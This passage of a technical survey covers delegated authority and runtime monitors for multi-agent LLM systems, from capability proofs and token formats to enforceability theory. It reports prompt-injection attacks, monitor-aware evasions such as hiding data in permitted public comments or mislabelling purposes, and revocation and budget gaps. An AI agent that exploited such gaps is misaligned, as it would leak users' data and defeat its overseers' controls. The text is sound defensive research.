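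Now assume the claim holds for Gₖ. The monitor creates Gₖ₊₁ only if Gₖ₊₁ ⊑ Gₖ, which gives Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ. By assumption Sₖ ⊆ S₀, so Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ S₀. The same argument applies to labels and operations. It also applies to purposes, because a path that extends an extension of p₀ also extends p₀. Depths are whole numbers and dₖ₊₁ < dₖ, so dₖ₊₁ ≤ dₖ − 1 ≤ d₀ − (k + 1). The claim therefore holds for Gₖ₊₁, and by induction for the whole chain.

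Any action the monitor allows under Gₖ uses a sink in Sₖ, and therefore one in S₀. The root grant likewise allows the action's purpose, operation and labels, so no descendant can do anything the root grant does not cover. Since no depth can fall below zero, the chain has at most d₀ hand-offs.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

1. Only a trusted adapter can create root grants. The adapter is conventional software that turns the user's request into a grant. The proof compares descendants with the root grant, and says nothing about whether that grant matches what the user wanted.
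2. Agents cannot forge capabilities, use one that belongs to another agent, or alter the monitor's table.
3. Every delegation and every action that moves data passes through the monitor, which is Anderson's requirement of complete mediation.
4. The labels on an action describe the data correctly. If an agent can declare that the contract has no label, then L_a is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every L.
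5. A sink's name always leads to the same place. If `user.response` starts forwarding to an outside address, the proof still holds for the name but no longer protects the data.
6. No revocation takes effect between the monitor's check and the action.

The argument also fails for rights that agents use up. Suppose a grant allowed ten emails and the orchestrator gave two workers ten each. Neither worker's limit exceeds the orchestrator's, but together they can send twenty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the children's budgets to total no more than the parent's remaining budget. It also requires atomic accounting, so that two simultaneous requests cannot use the same allowance. DelegateGuard avoids the problem because its grants have no budgets.

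### Revoking a whole subtree

Revoking a capability in DelegateGuard also revokes every capability that descends from it. When the user cancels the contract task, the system revokes the orchestrator's grant and, with it, the formatter's. The monitor checks all of a capability's ancestors at every action, so a worker that starts after the cancellation cannot use its old grant, even to send something to a permitted sink. Many agent frameworks queue work, which makes such late starts likely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists delegates that keep running after their supervisor has stopped as one of two main authorisation failures. It concludes that revocation has to interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start would miss a later revocation.

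Miller and colleagues describe an older scheme, from 1974, that revokes access without a table. A program hands out a reference to an intermediary, which relays requests to the real resource. Disabling the intermediary ends access for the recipient and for anyone the recipient passed the reference to. Systems that save and restore agents need a further rule. In the Agent libOS runtime (Zhang, 2026), a copy made from a saved state does not regain a grant that someone has since revoked.

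Revocation is more complicated when orchestrators share an agent. If two orchestrators delegate to the same specialist and one withdraws, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) argue in *VERA* that the specialist should keep working if either delegation alone was enough, and that only agents that have lost every path to a valid root should stop. In 500 replayed runs of LangGraph workflows, revoking the whole subtree would have cut off shared agents in 320 cases where another path remained. DelegateGuard avoids part of this problem because it revokes capabilities rather than agents, so the specialist would keep the capability it received from the other orchestrator. But any helper whose capability came from the withdrawn delegation would stop until the specialist issued it a new one.

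Revocation can also come too late. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a shutdown in which the remote service acknowledges the cancellation, the token stops working and the local process exits, but a remote worker can still act on a message that a queue has already accepted. In their tests, the late action went through in two runs that used cancellation alone and in one that retired the authority only at its source. It failed when the service that carries out the action also refused anything that depended on the old authority. For the contract, this means revoking the formatter's grant cannot recall an email the mail service has already accepted for later delivery.

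### DelegateGuard's experiments

Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing customer notes. Each has one legitimate sink. The attacker's text arrives through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacker tries to send data outside, widen a delegate's authority or act after a revocation. Combining the workflows, channels and goals gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks, each with a matching legitimate task.

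DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate tasks. In a larger run on 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron, it allowed every reply to the user and blocked every transmission to an outside webhook. Another 180 variants of the workflows gave the same result. The monitor passes all these tests by construction, because every attack breaks a condition that it checks and any correct implementation would block it. The paper therefore treats the results as evidence that the code matches its specification, not as a measure of resistance to attackers.

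Another experiment tested whether models would attempt the attacks. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and the monitor blocked every one. Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate comparison of 27 models, in which 15 leading models attempted unauthorised calls 18.9% of the time on average, against 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones. Better models reduce the need for a monitor, but the leading group's average is still far from zero.

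The team then ran 90 longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, half of them under attack. The agents exchanged messages, and when the monitor denied a call, they received its reasons and could retry once. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks with the monitor running. All nine leaks came from code review, where the permitted sink is a comment that outsiders can read.

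A harder test used 26 attacks that Tran-Truong and colleagues designed with knowledge of the monitor. Some still requested authority that the grant lacked. The others tried to stay within the grant by manipulating purpose names, leaving out labels, passing data through shared memory, or hiding data in a permitted public comment. The team compared DelegateGuard with a static allowlist of sinks, a monitor that checks which labels may reach which sinks, and an output filter that blocks any text containing the secret. Of ten separate cases, five tested revocation by having a worker act after the task had been cancelled. In the other five, a worker sent a permitted sink data that its grant did not cover.

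| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | False blocks in 5 legitimate tasks | Violations allowed in 10 revocation and wrong-data cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Static allowlist | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Label-flow monitor | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Output filter | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On the 26 attacks, DelegateGuard did no better than the plain allowlist. Both let through the same three, which again used the public code-review comment. The paper proves that no monitor that ignores content can close this gap. On a wider set of 93 attacks, DelegateGuard did slightly better, with 9 leaks to the allowlist's 12.

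Capabilities do better than an allowlist in the ten revocation and wrong-data cases. These results also follow from the designs, because an allowlist has no record of cancelled tasks or of what data a worker may move, and so cannot deny a call on either ground. The cases show that DelegateGuard can express rules that an allowlist cannot, but they don't measure how often a real company would need those rules. The output filter also blocked all ten, but it stopped four of the five legitimate tasks too.

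Results were similar for complete workflows. Across 450 runs with scripted agents, the leak rate under attack was 73% without a defence and 20% with each of DelegateGuard, the allowlist and the label-flow monitor. Agents completed every legitimate task under these three defences. The output filter stopped every leak, but agents completed only 20% of legitimate tasks under it. DelegateGuard's check took one to two microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

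### One unnecessary sink

All these results assume a well-chosen root grant. To test that assumption, Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor unchanged and reran the 45 attacks with eleven versions of the adapter's output. With the narrowest sufficient grant, no attack succeeded and the monitor blocked no legitimate task. When the adapter added a single external webhook for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

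The 30 attacks that succeeded either sent data outside or widened a delegate's authority. Once the root grant included the webhook, sending data there was permitted, and a child grant that included the webhook no longer exceeded its parent. Only the 15 attacks that followed a revocation still failed. The induction proof remained valid because no descendant grant exceeded the root grant.

Leaving out the right to transmit blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, which users would report immediately. Extra delegation depth and an unused operation made no difference in these workflows. The unnecessary webhook caused no false blocks, so a company could run with it for months without any sign of a problem. DelegateGuard's design therefore requires a user's confirmation or a company rule before the adapter adds a new external sink to a grant.

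## Passing authority between separate systems

DelegateGuard can compare every grant with its parent because one table holds all the grants. If the orchestrator instead hands the formatting to a worker at another company, and that worker calls a rendering service at a third, neither of those companies can read the table. Each request therefore has to carry evidence of its own authority.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists what a service has to establish when such a request arrives: which agent is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority, and which person the agent ultimately acts for. Ideally the service does this without calling the organisation where the chain began. A signed token can carry all these facts, because they don't change after it is issued. But DelegateGuard's table also records revocations, and a token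 cannot include a revocation made after it was issued. Limits shared by several agents have the same problem, because the amount remaining changes as the agents use it.

### Building a macaroon

A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents the design, which was made for cloud services. The token relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Only someone with the key can compute the value, and the key can't be worked out from it.

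Suppose the company's document service holds a secret root key K. It chooses a random identifier for a new token, and each further step adds a restriction, called a caveat:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "document = contract-17")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 17:00")
```

Each result becomes the key for the next step. A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the last value in the chain, which is its signature.

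The document service adds the first caveat and gives the orchestrator a macaroon with the signature s1. To let the worker only read the contract, and only until five o'clock, the orchestrator adds two more caveats, computing s2 from s1 and then s3 from s2. It sends the worker the full list of caveats with s3.

The worker can add another caveat, such as a limit to one network address, because s3 is the key for the next step. The worker cannot remove the time limit without s2, the signature of the shorter list, or change "read" to "write" without s1, and it cannot compute either signature from s3. It could append "operation = write", but the service requires every caveat to hold, and no request is both a read and a write.

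When the worker presents the macaroon, the document service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. Removing, changing or reordering a caveat would produce a different result. The service then tests each caveat against the request. The orchestrator must keep s1 secret, because a worker that obtained it could start again from the wider token.

### Third-party caveats and Biscuit

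A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the orchestrator might require its company's task service to confirm that the user has not cancelled the task. The orchestrator creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat. One is for the task service and comes with the condition to check, and the other is for the document service. If the task is still active, the task service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the worker presents along with the first. The document service decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to verify the second macaroon.

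The task service and the document service need no direct relationship for this to work. The proof can expire within seconds, so the worker loses access soon after a cancellation. However, the worker has to keep requesting new proofs while the task continues.

Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K. The document service cannot share K with the rendering service, since anyone with K can make a macaroon with no caveats. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and state that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption.

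Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures to avoid the problem. The issuer signs the first block of restrictions with a private key, and any service with the public key can verify tokens but not issue them. Each block also contains a new public key, and the holder receives the matching private key. To add restrictions, the holder signs another block with this private key and creates a new key pair for the next holder. Removing a block would require a private key that the earlier holder did not pass on.

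### Token exchange records who acted

OAuth is a widely used framework through which people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the application an access token. In OAuth token exchange, a 2020 extension, an agent gives the authorization server one token and receives another, which can record a chain of delegates. Suppose a user named Ana starts the contract task:

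```
Orchestrator's token
  sub:   ana
  act:   { sub: orchestrator }
  scope: contracts.read email.send

Worker's token
  sub:   ana
  act:   { sub: worker, act: { sub: orchestrator } }
  scope: contracts.read email.send
```

The worker's token accurately records that the worker acts for the orchestrator, which acts for Ana. It also lets the worker send email. The authorization server could have left `email.send` out of the scope, but the record of actors doesn't require it to. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft proposal for a stricter token, calls this nested record "informational only".

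A macaroon, by contrast, enforces every restriction but does not identify who added each one unless the holders add their names. An auditor may therefore need both kinds of information, and a design that provides only one can look more complete than it is. Reece adds that under token exchange, a service in another company cannot verify from the token alone that each hop narrowed the authority or that intermediaries left the user's identity unchanged.

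Token exchange lets the authorization server refuse each delegation, whereas a macaroon's issuer may not learn of a new delegate until that delegate makes a request.

When two companies run separate authorization servers, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends that the agent first exchange its token for a signed grant, then present the grant to the other company's server to obtain an access token. The second server still has to trust the first. For calls inside a service, the paper recommends transaction tokens, which apply to one transaction and its details, so an attacker who steals the token for a $50 payment cannot use it to authorize a $5,000 payment.

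### Binding a token to its holder

Plain macaroons and many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use them. If the worker's token ends up in a log file, whoever reads the log can fetch the contract until the token expires.

Holder binding ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the worker's public key in the token, and the worker proves with each request or connection that it has the matching private key.

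Two OAuth standards let a caller prove that it holds the key bound to its token. With mutual TLS, the caller proves this when the encrypted connection opens, while DPoP adds a signed proof to each request. Kasselman and colleagues warn that gateways and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another, which breaks proof at the connection level. Proof attached to a request survives these intermediaries, but an attacker may be able to replay it, so the service needs to accept each proof only for a short time and check for repeated requests. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, says that macaroons can include the binding as a caveat but have no formal standard.

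Binding protects against theft but not against prompt injection. If the sentence in the contract misleads the worker, the worker makes the harmful request with its own valid key. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also requires developers to keep credentials away from the language model, so that injected text cannot make the model disclose them, but the agent can still use the credentials on the model's behalf.

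Binding also doesn't help if the worker has another way to get access. Reece points out that an agent with the user's own login or a saved session can ignore the delegated token. This is a failure of complete mediation, which a better token format cannot fix.

### IETF work on agent delegation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standards, has received many proposals for agent delegation. According to *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group on 1 June that people had submitted 32 related drafts in six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. Fletcher had used Claude to find and evaluate the drafts because one person could not read them all. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism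 than the `sub` and `act` fields.

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further than most. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, adopted it, and the working-group draft `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` has replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the text a standard. The original draft combines existing standards and defines no new protocol.

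Reece's paper is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which carries no IETF endorsement. It sets requirements without choosing a mechanism. These are also individual drafts:

- Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes tokens that a holder can narrow offline and any service with the root issuer's verification key can check. It expires on 17 December 2026 unless its author renews it.
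- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, requires the verifier to check every link in a chain and not only the last.
- *Agent Delegation Chain* adds a cryptographic link from each delegation to its parent, along with offline checks of scope, depth and expiry.
- Kumar (2026), in *DAAP*, combines user consent, holder binding and narrowing through token exchange.
- Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, combines existing mechanisms to revoke a chain of delegations in real time.
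- Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, proposes a signed statement at each hop that the delegate's scope is no wider than its parent's. This draft expired in October 2026.

The proposals have much in common, especially the rule that authority may only narrow. They differ more on where verification happens and what state it needs, so agents built to different drafts may be unable to check each other's tokens.

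### AgentCap's tokens for individual calls

AgentCap, the system by Suresh and Gao that checks where sensitive arguments came from, issues a new token for each proposed call. The process has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose.
2. A policy engine checks the agent, the purpose and the source of any protected arguments. It also checks that the agent holds any prerequisite permissions and that the new one would not create a forbidden combination.
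3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action, resource and purpose. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
4. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. It checks the signature, expiry, revocation, remaining budget and agent identity, and compares the token with the requested action and resource.

Declaring a purpose only prevents the agent from using a token for a different purpose. It is no evidence of good intentions, because the model supplies the purpose. The policy engine also keeps a trust score for each agent and lowers it by 30% after each denial. With the default settings, three denials in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.274, and the engine then revokes all the agent's tokens. This limits an attacker's attempts, but a badly written policy could shut down an honest agent after a few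 false blocks.

An agent can delegate its token to a worker in the same session by signing a new token for the worker. The new token keeps the same action and resource. Its budget and expiry cannot exceed those of the original token, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller.

The gateway verifies this chain from leaf to root, starting with the worker's token. It verifies the delegator's signature, checks that nobody has revoked the token, and compares the token's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits from the time of delegation. It then repeats these checks for each parent up to the root token, which must have the policy engine's signature. The gateway checks the whole chain at each call because an earlier agent might have widened its authority or lost it since. These checks took a median of 151 microseconds for three levels.

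Besides AgentDojo, Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | Utility under attack with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
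| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

They ran each condition only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary from run to run. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large falls in attack success, but it could explain the small rise in utility with GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

In a comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under attack also completed more user tasks with AgentCap (74.88%) than with Progent (59.64%), at about the same attack success rate. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies in advance, while the model generated Progent's policies during the runs, so the difference may be due as much to the policies as to the enforcement systems.

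These benchmark results provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence for AgentCap's delegation chains comes from scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run systems to future work.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

Developers cannot assume that an agent framework includes these protections. In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access to tools, so they have a commercial interest in finding the default protections inadequate.

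They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They also listed eight requirements, including narrowing at each hop, holder binding, revocation and decisions made outside the model. Their methods differed:

| System | Method | Result with default settings |
|---|---|---|
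| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model | Vulnerable to all four threats and met none of the requirements |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Same |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Same |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 authorization rules | Analysed the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, vulnerable to the other three threats |

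The Model Context Protocol handles stolen tokens better because each token works only with a specified server. But it has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another. The paper's finer ratings are less reliable. One table lists the protocol as having partial support for key rotation and revocation but none for audit, while another reverses all three ratings.

The main finding about the frameworks is still plausible, because Mellafe Zuvic independently found a similar gap in LangGraph and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Developers can add their own checks, so the finding applies to the frameworks' defaults but not to all applications built on them.

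Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a service that issues narrower tokens at each hop and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and resisted 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as expected of any correct keyed-hash implementation. The attack succeeded when the attacker could present both a stolen token and the victim's identity. The design explicitly assumes that an attacker cannot present that identity.

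In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, and all 8,100 actions in the environment with an unrestricted bearer token. The first number is the average size of the delegated tasks and the second is the size of the simulation, so their ratio is weak evidence about real companies. The more useful result is that, with the broker, adding tools to the environment does not increase what the sub-agent can reach.

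Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, in a test that used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi have not integrated the broker into the frameworks or released its code. Their broker issues every token and makes every decision itself, so the experiments do not test how independent companies would verify one another's delegations.

### How five calls become ten

As the ten-email grant showed, attenuation does not cap what several delegates use up together, and the excess grows with each level of delegation. Suppose an orchestrator has a token for five calls to a paid rendering service and delegates to two workers:

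```
Orchestrator: 5 calls
  Worker A:   5 calls     5 ≤ 5, allowed
  Worker B:   5 calls     5 ≤ 5, allowed
```

Together the workers can make ten calls. If each of them delegates to two more agents in the same way, those four agents can make twenty. In general, if each agent has a budget of *b* calls and *m* delegates, the agents *d* levels down can make *b* × *m*^*d* calls in total. Attenuation limits each path from the root, but not the total across paths.

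One solution, used by the Agent Operating System, is to split the budget, for instance into three calls for worker A and two for worker B. The rendering service cannot verify the split from worker A's token, because it does not show what worker B received. Trusted software has to keep a record of the split. The orchestrator is a poor choice for this, since an injected instruction could lead it to hand out the same allowance twice. Splitting can also waste calls, because worker A fails on its fourth call even if worker B has two left.

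A shared counter avoids this waste. Both workers draw on one allowance of five, so if worker A makes four calls, worker B can make only one. The counter needs the same atomic accounting that the Agent Operating System requires.

AgentCap's delegation rule requires only that a child's budget not exceed its parent's. Suresh and Gao describe checking the remaining budget at the gateway, but they describe no counter shared by sibling tokens, so their published rule does not prevent the ten calls. Kumar explicitly leaves budget ledgers to separate specifications. The offline checks in *Agent Delegation Chain* cover scope, depth and expiry, none of which limits the total number of calls siblings can make.

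Every macaroon derived from the same root keeps the same identifier, so the rendering service could keep one shared count for that identifier and count the use of all descendants toward it. The hash chain does not track use, so the service would need to store the count and update it with each call.

A human approval for a single payment raises the same problem, with a budget of one. Reece requires that a service accept the approval at most once and that a refused attempt not use it up. The approval must also specify the exact action and its target. If only one service controls that target, it can keep the record of used approvals locally. If several servers can make the payment, they have to share that record, or two of them might accept the same approval.

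### Information still in transit

A revocation has no effect on a service until the service receives it. Suppose the user cancels the contract task at noon and the rendering service updates its list of revoked tokens once a minute. The worker may still be able to use the service for about a minute, plus any delay in delivering the update. If its token expires in 30 seconds, the worker can continue for at most 30 seconds.

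Reece therefore requires a maximum age for revocation information. A service whose list is older than this should refuse the request. This limits the delay, but a fault in the update system can then block legitimate work. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending notices when access changes, which is usually faster than waiting for the next scheduled update, although a notice has no effect until it arrives.

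The same delay affects decisions that depend on another agent's work. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which a TestRunner agent tests a code change and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. The change passes the required tests, and the Committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the Committer makes its decision while the failure message is still in transit, so it merges the change.

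Causal Past Logic is a language for writing rules about what an agent could know when it makes a decision. An event is in the agent's causal past if it happened earlier at that agent or if a chain of delivered messages connects it to the decision. The failed test happened before the merge, but it is not in the Committer's causal past.

The logic's main operator, written @, looks up the latest visible event at another agent. For a decision *e*, the latest visible event at agent B is:

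```
last_B(e) = the latest event f at B such that f ≤ e
```

Here f ≤ e means that f is e itself or lies in its causal past. The testing part of the merge rule is:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and
@TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending)
            since status = passed)
```

The first condition requires the test result to be for the version the Committer is about to merge. The second requires a pass with no visible failure or new round of testing after it. The full rule has similar conditions for a security scan.

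To evaluate the rule, each agent maintains a vector clock, a list of how many events it knows about at every agent. It sends this list with each message, together with the values that the rules need. The recipient keeps the larger count for each agent and the values that belong to it. Here is a simplified version of the merge, counting the TestRunner's events from the start of the tests:

| Event | TestRunner's own count | Committer's count for the TestRunner | Status visible to the Committer |
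|---|---|---|---|
| Tests start | 1 | 0 | None |
| Tests pass | 2 | 0 | None |
| TestRunner sends the pass | 3 | 0 | None |
| Committer receives the pass | 3 | 3 | Passed |
| A later test fails | 4 | 3 | Passed |
| TestRunner sends the failure | 5 | 3 | Passed |
| Committer merges the change | 5 | 3 | Passed |
| Committer receives the failure | 5 | 5 | Failed |

If the two messages arrived in reverse order, the Committer would keep the failure, because the older message has the smaller count.

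Bollig proves that this local calculation always agrees with the logic's definition. For a run M, an event e at agent A and any rule φ that the agents monitor:

```
A's monitor returns true for φ at e   ⇔   M, e ⊨ φ
```

The right-hand side means that φ holds at e under the formal definition. The proof is by induction on the events. When an agent receives a message, its own knowledge and the sender's knowledge each cover an initial part of every other agent's history. The longer part contains the shorter one, so keeping the larger count gives exactly the events now visible. Bollig also checked the theorem in the Lean proof assistant.

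The theorem guarantees that the Committer applies the rule correctly to the information it has, but not that the code change is safe. It assumes that messages carry accurate monitoring data. When messages pass between companies, a compromised agent could report a false count or test result, so the recipient would need a way to authenticate the data and a reason to trust its source.

Monitoring adds little overhead for a small team of agents. In the code-review example, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message.

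### Central and local checks

A monitor with a complete log, ordered by when agents sent their messages, would place the failed test before the merge and block the merge. But if the TestRunner's report has not yet reached the log, a central monitor will make the same mistake as the Committer unless it waits.

Central checking does help when a change, such as a user's cancellation, has reached the central authorization service but not every other system. That service can refuse the next request immediately, wherever the worker is, and can also keep the shared counter for a family of tokens. However, every call then depends on a response from that service. Reece lists three drawbacks of such calls between companies: added delay, dependence on another organisation's systems, and loss of privacy, since the originating company learns when and where its agents use their authority.

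Local checking avoids these drawbacks but may rely on outdated information. Short token lifetimes reduce this risk, though agents then need new tokens more often. The cryptography is rarely the bottleneck. AgentCap and the VotalAI broker both complete their checks in well under a millisecond, but those measurements exclude requests to another company over the internet, which usually take far longer.

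A system can choose between checking a short-lived token locally and consulting a central monitor according to the harm that an outdated decision could cause. A service that renders a contract might check a 30-second token locally before it formats a page. Before an agent emails the contract to another company, the mail service could request a current decision from the central monitor and refuse to send the email if it receives none. The user might still cancel after that decision but before the email is sent. To close this gap, the system would have to put the cancellation and the send in a single order, so that a cancellation that comes first always blocks the email.

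## What a monitor of one run can enforce

Even if the contract task's monitor meets all of Anderson's requirements and has a complete record of earlier calls in the right order, it can enforce only some policies, and computer scientists have worked out which ones.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a property of single traces. Any trace that violates it does so after finitely many events, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. One safety property is the rule that once any agent has read the contract, no agent may email an outside address. The first forbidden email breaks this rule permanently. Spending limits and bans on acting after the user cancels are also safety properties.

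A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, and any finite trace can be extended so that it does. For example, "the user eventually receives a summary" is a liveness property. Even after a thousand calls without a summary, the next call could deliver one, so no finite trace proves a violation. The terms "safety" and "liveness" don't reflect how dangerous a violation is. For example, a rule that an agent must eventually close a gas valve is a liveness property.

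In symbols, let P be the set of runs that a policy permits. P is a safety property if, for every run x outside P:

```
there is an n such that, for every continuation y,   x₁ x₂ … xₙ y ∉ P
```

Those first n events are a bad prefix, a beginning that no permitted run has.

### Schneider's argument

The classic account of what monitors can enforce dates from 2000 and comes from Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*. It rests on three premises:

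1. The monitor judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. It decides whether to stop a run using only the events so far.
3. Its only response to a violation is to stop the run.

A monitor that enforces a policy must stop every forbidden run after a finite number of events. Its decision depends only on the events so far, so it would also stop every other run that begins with them. To avoid cutting off legitimate work, it can stop a run only when no permitted run begins the same way. Every forbidden run must therefore have a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no permitted run shares, which makes the policy a safety property.

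The first premise excludes policies about sets of runs, called hyperproperties, such as a rule that the summary must not depend on what a secret clause contains. The second excludes decisions based on predictions of what the program will do next. If developers could prove that a program always confirms a payment after making it, a monitor could rely on the proof and let the payment through. Developers can sometimes prove this kind of thing about conventional code, but not about a language model that chooses its next call as it goes. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* combine these premises into the rule that acceptance depends only on the current execution and rejection only on its prefix.

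Schneider also introduced security automata, which specify exactly the policies that such monitors can enforce. A security automaton has a set of states and moves between them as actions arrive. If the current state has no move for an action, the monitor stops the run. The contract rule needs two states:

| Current state | Read the contract | Email a colleague | Email an outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
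| Contract unread | Move to "contract read" | Stay | Stay |
| Contract read | Stay | Stay | No move, so stop |

The automaton's state records only one fact about the history, whether anyone has read the contract. Cedar's basic policies amount to an automaton with a single state, so they had to treat the two supplier emails alike.

### Safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the earlier account by considering what a monitor can compute. For example, a rule might forbid an agent to start any program that would run forever. This is a safety property because a violation is definite the moment such a program starts. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, so no monitor can apply the rule exactly. A company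 could instead set a ten-minute limit and kill any program that reaches it. A monitor can enforce that rule, though it also stops some slow programs that would have finished.

Other violations occur without any action that the monitor could refuse. If a policy requires confirmation within an hour of each payment, it is violated when an hour passes without confirmation, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For agents, a monitor can only observe the passage of time, a user's cancellation or an incoming email.

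### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker dropped the assumption that a monitor can only stop a run. Their edit automata, from 2005, can also suppress and insert actions. This lets them enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed.

When the agent proposes a payment, the edit automaton holds it back. If the agent later proposes the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. Otherwise, it never releases the payment. Either way, the actions that take effect satisfy the policy.

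Holding the payment works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent usually needs the result of one call before it makes the next, and the confirmation might require a receipt number that the bank issues only after paying. The monitor would then have to release the payment first, and it couldn't take the money back if the confirmation never came. If the confirmation is a manager's approval, which needs no receipt, an ordinary outbox can hold the payment until the approval arrives.

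### Ray's enforceability theorem

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a gate that must decide on each action immediately, before it irreversibly takes effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Unlike Schneider's monitor, it can block one action and let the run continue.

A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if every action goes through unchanged whenever the proposed run complies with the policy. Effective enforcement requires both properties, because a gate that blocks everything is still sound and one that allows everything is still transparent.

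Ray's first theorem covers any policy that permits at least one run. A deterministic gate can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The policy is a safety property.
- The gate can recognise every good prefix, meaning every beginning that some permitted run has.

The gate has a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters. It also receives answers from outside to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, and Ray separately treats judges that make mistakes.

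One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the current prefix and blocks exactly those actions that would make it bad. The gate therefore prevents every bad prefix and never blocks an action in a compliant run.

For the other direction, suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then it forbids some run even though every beginning of that run could still continue into a permitted one. At each step, the gate has the same information as in one of those permitted runs, so transparency forces it to allow the action. It therefore allows the entire forbidden run, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that neither making random decisions nor substituting actions avoids this contradiction.

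The payment policy shows the problem in its smallest form:

| Proposed run | Does the policy permit it? | Information at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, then confirmation | Yes | A payment, with no earlier actions |
| Payment, and never a confirmation | No | A payment, with no earlier actions |

The gate must make the same decision in both rows. If it allows the payment, it is unsound because of the second run. If it blocks the payment, it is not transparent because of the first.

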